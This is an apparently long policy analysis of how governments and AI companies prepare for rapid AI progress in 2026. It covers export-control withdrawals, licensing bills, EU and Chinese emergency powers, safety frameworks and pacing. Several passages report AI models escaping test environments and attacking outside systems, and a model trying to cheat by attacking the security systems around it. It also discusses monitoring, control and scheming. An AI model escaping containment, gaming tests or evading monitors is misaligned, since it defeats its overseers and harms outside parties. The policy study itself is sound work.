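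In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study how advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, might develop and how the armed forces should adopt it and manage its risks. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027. The mandate is close to an instruction to plan for fast progress, but it covers only the armed forces and calls for a study, which does not itself provide staff or powers.

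In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order also created a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information about software flaws. Just Security pointed out that the order cited no law that would allow compulsory approval, and expected the courts to block any permit system without such a law behind it.

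### Did the June withdrawal follow a plan?

On 12 June 2026, the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain how export controls could take a product off the domestic market. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

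OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that this should not become "the long-term default" and warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

Officials seem to have been improvising in June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration did not finalise its framework for early access until early August. The Commerce Department also used a power unrelated to voluntary access. Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released, while OpenAI limited a model before its full release. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a pattern of "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

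Another reading is that the administration acted deliberately. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from an American think tank, notes that its author predicted as soon as Trump signed the order that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the result. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought the treatment of OpenAI settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. But a general intention to control releases is different from a contingency plan, which would have specified what officials should look for, which order to issue and when to lift it.

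Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and noted that Anthropic itself thought governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It also mentioned the suspicion that officials were not very frightened by the model and were pursuing a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Nobody outside the government can rule that out, because the government has not published the standard it applied. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about its framework.

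The episode did make American action credible, since every AI company now knows that the government is willing to take a model off the market. It also showed that the government could use its export power. But companies and their customers still can't tell what would trigger the next order, so a hospital that relies on one of these models doesn't know when it might need a substitute. The order also had no obvious end date. Under the invented government's rule that every order lapses after 14 days, a minister would have had to decide on 26 June whether to renew it, and give reasons.

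### Proposals for a regular American system

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give such decisions a legal basis. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
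| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast AI's abilities grow |

Of the three, Transformer describes only the SAFE AI Act as dealing with the pace of progress. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, its latest rate, it would be 32 times longer by then.

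The IFP proposal on automated AI research builds on a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop ways to "pace" that research. Under the institute's if-then rule, officials would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading the use of existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Even under this rule, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

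IFP's proposal does not yet contain a trigger because it leaves the thresholds to later analysis. That is understandable given how much the measurements differ. Anthropic's figures show its recent models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests had found no speed-up by August 2026. IFP would first seek better information by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. It also recommends research on technical ways to verify what an AI developer is doing with its computers. Without such methods, a government would have to trust a company's own account of whether it had crossed a threshold.

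Reporting rules would be quicker to introduce. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, then investigate the cause and strengthen defences. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside systems, and other developers reported similar cases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for building government response capabilities before the next major incident.

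A reporting duty works only if companies and officials agree on what to report, and a 24-hour deadline is little help if it starts only when someone recognises the incident. A RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control and did not agree on its warning signs. The report also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

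### The European Union

The EU has the clearest powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission can also act on its own suspicions. Companies can therefore look up who decides and under what law, which they could not do in Washington in June.

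The Act is less suited to a sudden leap in AI. Its definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that became ten times better at AI research overnight would not meet it. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm. At ten times today's pace, AI would make five months of progress in 15 days.

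A leap might also begin before the Act applies, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which AI agents escaped in 2026, according to The Next Web. An intelligence explosion would probably start in this kind of internal work, with a company using an unreleased model to build the next one. The Commission could keep the finished product out of Europe, but the fastest progress might be over by then.

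The first serious use of these powers may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents as soon as that month. OpenAI had disclosed its incident more than four months earlier, on 21 July. That delay is normal when gathering evidence for a fine, but much too long when containing an AI system. The Commission needs a separate, much faster procedure for containment, and it could rehearse one with the companies now.

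### China and the line to Washington

China grades emergencies more systematically than the other three governments. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, uses four levels of severity and four warning colours, and a more severe emergency brings in a higher tier of government. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, wrote in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that the country's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.

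China's rules for cybersecurity incidents grade severity by exact thresholds. Since November 2025, an incident has been in the top level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than 100 million people or causes direct losses of more than 100 million yuan. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour. These thresholds would apply to an AI system's attack on a bank, but they are based on the damage rather than the attacker's abilities.

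Risk levels designed for AI exist mainly as proposals. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for AI developers with yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. It covers AI that carries out AI research without proper control, which is one cause of fast progress. The framework is voluntary, and crossing a red line would not by itself oblige the Chinese state to act.

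After a summit with China in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) had recommended such back-channels in March, comparing them to the "red phones" of the Cold War. It also recommended technical tools for responding to incidents, such as procedures for shutting down a model and distributing software fixes quickly.

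The channel could matter greatly in a case like RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which American players had to work out whether China had attacked them or could help them. It will be much more useful if the two governments agree beforehand which events to report and who will answer at night. IFP suggests they use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.

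### Central banks

Central banks regularly test how an unlikely recession would affect the banks they supervise, and they could examine a fast-AI scenario with the same staff and methods. Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, came close to doing this in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025). They drew four possible paths for American output per person. One continued the historical trend, and another rose slightly faster because of AI. In the third, machines improved so quickly that scarcity ended and output shot upwards. In the fourth, machines wiped out humanity and output fell to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving the two extreme paths much weight and recommended no policy to prepare for either.

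Extinction and unlimited wealth would be of little use as stress-test scenarios, because a bank can do nothing about the first and needs no extra capital for the second. Lenders have more to fear from a future like the British government's Take-Off scenario, in which output grows quickly but many people lose their jobs. The economist Anton Korinek described similar futures in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Artificial general intelligence arrives within 20 years in one scenario and within five in another. In both, wages eventually collapse even though output rises.

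Ordinary bank stress tests tend to miss the risk of AI raising unemployment while output grows, because their adverse scenarios combine high unemployment with falling output. Suppose a bank has lent £60 billion to households and holds £5 billion of capital. If AI puts enough people out of work that a tenth of those loans default, and the bank recovers 60 per cent of what it is owed on them, it loses £2.4 billion, almost half its capital. This could happen during an economic boom, when a supervisor watching output figures would see no reason for concern.

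The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run stress tests designed for AI. The committee was mainly thinking of shocks to financial markets, but the Bank could include a jobs scenario in the same exercise without a new law and without saying how likely the scenario was.

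### Are general emergency powers enough?

British officials have a reasonable case against building separate arrangements for every new danger. In July 2026 Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that the people who know a sector best should prepare for its emergencies. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, added that if the government invented a "wholly distinct model", staff would see resilience as a separate task rather than part of their work. Much of the work in an AI emergency would be familiar, such as finding ministers, warning the public and keeping hospitals open. Arrangements that staff use every month are also less likely to decay.

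This is a good argument for using the same crisis staff and alert system, but it is less convincing for legal powers and technical knowledge. When a committee member asked about cyberattacks that use AI, the witnesses mentioned the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, but mostly recommended basic precautions such as firewalls and software updates. Those will stop many attacks, but they won't help a minister decide how to respond to an AI system that is already inside the network. Eagle also defended the War Books, which are special plans for an unlikely event, saying the government needs them so that in a conflict "we are not making up as we go along".

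The Cabinet Office's review of the Civil Contingencies Act also weakens the case for general powers. According to the review, governments usually rely on emergency laws written for one sector, such as energy or water, partly because the people who have to obey them already know what they contain. An emergency law written for AI should have the same advantage for AI companies and the hospitals that depend on them.

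Special powers make abuse easier. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that a government that can stop a company from releasing its product can also extract concessions from it. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what AI models may output. The suspicion that a feud was behind the June withdrawal shows how quickly people stop trusting such a power when they can't see why it was used. Britain's proposed supplier orders have a similar weakness because, Martin reports, ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company that received the order from discussing it.

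In June the American government used export controls against Anthropic, though Congress had not designed them for this purpose, so it did not need a special AI law. Opponents of AI-specific powers therefore have to explain how Anthropic was better off without such a law. A narrow law with a published trigger, a short time limit and a right of appeal might leave officials less room for abuse than they have now. IFP makes avoiding misuse one of its five criteria for new measures. It also warns that if serious harm comes before anyone has prepared, public anger could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

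The invented government can also budget for misuse of the withdrawal order. If ministers misused it once every 50 years, at a cost of £1 billion each time, that would add an average of £20 million a year to the £30 million that the plan and its false activations already cost. The break-even chance of a leap in AI would rise from 0.6 to 1 per cent a year. If a court hearing within 48 hours and the 14-day limit halved the expected cost of misuse, the break-even chance would fall to 0.8 per cent. These sums leave out harm that money cannot repair, such as silencing a government's critics, so the court has to be able to cancel an order immediately as well as award compensation later.

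## What AI companies have prepared

The first people to notice a sudden leap in AI will probably work at the company that caused it, because companies test new models and use them in their own research before anyone outside sees them. The leading companies have published contingency plans for such a discovery, called safety frameworks. These consist of if-then commitments, which state what the company will do if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability.

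### How the frameworks work

The best example of a framework working is Anthropic's preparation for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for stricter safeguards on any such model. The company prepared those safeguards while its models were still too weak to need them. The main one was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic put the safeguards into effect in May 2025, although it could not be sure whether its newest model needed them. Anthropic (2026) reports that the cost was reasonable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

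The tests worked less well than the safeguards. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The invented government found the same weakness in its own eight-week assessment.

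Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and is the ninth version. The table compares it with the frameworks that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Freedom to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model crosses a capability threshold | Planned safeguards and a public report on the risks; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board can change it after consulting an outside trust, and must publish the change |
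| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Leaders may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them, but must say so |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Safeguards and a written safety argument before release | Internal governance bodies | The company revises it periodically |

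In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous also have a product to sell. Anthropic lets outsiders check its reasoning more than the other two do. If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the company leaves important information out of the public report, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an opinion. The trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can demand a review at other times. But the policy doesn't let the reviewer or the trust stop a model.

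### What the law adds

California, New York and the EU have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
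| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code | Two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody has been harmed. This could give officials an early warning of lost control. Developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, where a leap in AI would probably start.

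The company still chooses its response. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer may weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made that kind of change in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

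Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were beyond any single company. RAND has judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

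Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

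Karnofsky is right about the text, but a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. The argument about impossible safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place, and any company can pause. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends almost entirely on what competitors would have done during a pause.

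Like the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's revised policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which could serve as a trigger for responding to fast AI progress. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own work, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of compounding growth into one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, by the measure Anthropic uses as an example, it would instead improve 81-fold.

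Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the speed of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But METR's October estimate of progress at Anthropic was about twice the earlier rate, so the definition could now determine whether the company has crossed the threshold. Crossing it would commit Anthropic to better security, fuller records of AI development, more thorough testing and outside review, but would not by itself lead to a pause.

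### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level of cyber ability in its framework, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This planning assumption was well chosen. The scores of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months, and in February 2026 the company released the first model that it treated as High.

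Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

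OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest under new controls.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July and August | Paused some training for two weeks after its models escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical ability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
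| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI acted on an uncertain result within a day and made it public, which is what a trigger is supposed to achieve. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring under the new controls uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is a clearer rule than most government plans have.

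But OpenAI had not prepared much of this plan in advance. It defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which also prompted the two-week training pause. It did not require monitoring whenever Astra used tools until 7 August, after it had made the Critical finding. In the American military's terms, the framework was closer to a concept plan than an operation plan. Adding the details later worked because OpenAI controlled the model and could wait a few weeks. A company would have less time if a model were already copying itself to outside computers.

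OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other defences would have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve for Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did not try in any.

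The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) supports the Critical rating for both models. The models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but not of how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold against a determined criminal.

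The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which ran the tests the framework depends on. Other teams may do that work just as well, and OpenAI's response in August shows that somebody was still doing it. But the company has also said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and it is especially important for outsiders to be able to identify who is responsible for the framework while it is being revised.

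### Slowing down on purpose

Unlike safety frameworks, which respond to a dangerous model, pacing deliberately slows the work that would produce the next one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He announced what Anthropic itself would do in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November.

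Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains why. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

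Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It described this as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit and wants a law to impose one on every company. He proposed starting with 60 to 90 days.

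The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, soon estimated that the pretraining delay would gain a median of only two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Lifland thinks the group's model somewhat underestimates this gain. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

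The waiting periods have a larger effect because they interrupt the loop in which each model helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
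|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses do not confirm each other because they share a model, but they give a sense of scale. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait after each new model would produce an estimated 126 days of delay. If the effect grew in proportion, a full year of delay would require a wait of nearly six months after each model. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

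It is harsh, however, to judge the six-week pause by how many days it delays superintelligence. Anthropic wanted the time to secure a particular model before it existed, and the pause allows six weeks for that work even if superintelligence arrives almost as soon. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to making them safer, which the estimate for the pretraining delay leaves out. The 14-day wait is too short for the invented government's assessment team, which needs eight weeks to test a new model. The model would spend the last six of those weeks helping to build its successor. A 60-day wait would be just long enough for the test.

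### A limit that rivals could measure

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the suggested measure is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

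Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no company could go below without permission. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it changes smoothly as models improve and still works after a model can pass every test its developers can write.

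Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. That stage can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

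Kaplan's objection is strong, since OpenAI's own recent pauses largely concerned reinforcement learning. But the climate experiments described earlier suggest that rivals cooperate far more readily around an exact number than around a vague danger. A better agreement might set thresholds for perplexity, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and performance on a fixed set of hacking and research tasks, and apply the limit as soon as a model reaches any one of them. A company would then have to manipulate all three measures to avoid the limit, although three measures would also cause more false alarms than one.

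### Planning for the day after

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

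OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold exercises on a range of scenarios, and said these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's answer closely resembles the one the invented government wrote for its own staff. It is sensible because it commits the company to no forecast and does not require anyone to deny that a plan exists, as the European Central Bank's president did over Greece.

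Curi found that the executives' planning dealt mainly with a public and political revolt, and with quickly educating members of Congress before they resorted to a ban. That preparation has some public value, because legislators who understand the technology are less likely to pass a crude law in a panic. But it would not help a hospital whose systems have stopped working. Companies may well hold technical exercises too, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule suggests that the company has thought about containment. Outsiders cannot tell how often anyone practises containment, or whether the people who would answer the alarm have ever shut down an important training run at night.

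An exercise would also be more useful if the government took part. The companies know how their models work, and officials control the emergency services and the legal powers. If each side rehearses alone, nobody will correct its assumptions about the other.

### A plan for short timelines

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027 was plausible, and that companies which believed this had not published a sufficiently detailed plan for it. He considered that timeline likely, but thought anyone who gave it even a 10 per cent chance should want a plan.

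Hobbhahn deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that researchers would make no major breakthrough in alignment, that governments would adopt no major new laws or treaties, and that a company would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought a plan for these conditions had to achieve at least two things. The company must keep its model's weights secure, since nobody can supervise a stolen model. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also not be scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), because the company would rely on that AI to make its successors safe.

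Most of his proposed measures follow from the second aim. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep that reasoning readable even if it made models twice as expensive to run. Other AI systems would then monitor the reasoning and the model's actions. If the reasoning became unreadable, companies would rely on control, which means assuming a model is hostile and using methods meant to get useful work from it safely. He called these measures a minimum, and compared them to fitting brakes to a car without considering seat belts or airbags.

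Companies have since done some of this. OpenAI has added monitors that read a model's reasoning and can interrupt its work, though it extended them to all the relevant training and testing only after its models had attacked another company. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to what Hobbhahn asked for. It describes the company's research strategy at length and favours measures that staff could quickly apply to existing training methods in case powerful AI arrives early, but it does not specify who would do what in a given week.

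Others have questioned Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody will stop racing. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed different plans depending on how much governments and companies are willing to do. The most ambitious relies on an international agreement that provides about ten years of extra time. In a more modest plan, the leading company uses its lead of a few months to work on safety. In the least hopeful, a few dozen concerned employees do the work at a company that is not taking the danger seriously. Lifland and his colleagues want an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. They would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they safely could.

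These proposals are more compatible than they appear, because each suits a different level of cooperation. Hobbhahn's is useful because it requires the least cooperation. A company could adopt it now without asking anyone, and would lose little if a treaty later made it unnecessary. The risk is that a company may put less effort into ending the race once it has a plan for competing safely.

### Can a company bind itself?

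*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of the AI companies, describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic went further in its case for dropping its promise, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

Whether a careful AI company reduces the risk of disaster by pausing depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose three companies are in a close race. Two are careless, and each has a 6 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The third is careful and has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 12.5 per cent. If the careful company pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the chance falls to about 11.6 per cent. But if losing a careful competitor raises each rival's chance from 6 to 6.5 per cent, the overall chance is about 12.6 per cent,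 and the pause has not reduced the risk.

If the supposedly careful company has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, its rivals' chances would have to rise to 7.9 per cent before its pause did any harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore good for a company whose models really are much safer than everyone else's, but the company making the argument usually judges this itself. Anthropic has recognised this problem, and requires explicit approval from both its board and the outside trust when it justifies going ahead partly because its rivals are worse. Rivals might also respond to a pause by slowing down, which would make pausing look much better.

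Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some cases, depending on its competitors. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
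| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it may choose to |

According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the last row is the most likely of the three. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its training run in November, but nobody could have relied on it to do so beforehand. Its example may still have some influence. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). But Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to join the race as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate.

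A company could make a promise harder to break by giving somebody else the power to enforce it. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $2 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a framework would not affect its decision, but the threat of losing a $3 billion deposit would. An independent trustee would hold the deposit and give it away if the company started training without a reviewer's consent. The company would have to make the deposit while the delay still seemed unlikely, and its shareholders would need a good reason to accept it. Similar deposits by rivals might be one, though competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law.

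Legislation would solve that problem and bind careless companies as well as careful ones. Amodei asks for risk assessments, compulsory testing, a speed limit, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects its decisions to be contested, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Outside evaluators could start work before any legislation passes. Anthropic has already begun to embed some, and if its rivals did the same, each company would have better evidence about whether the others were keeping their promises, and less excuse for breaking its own.
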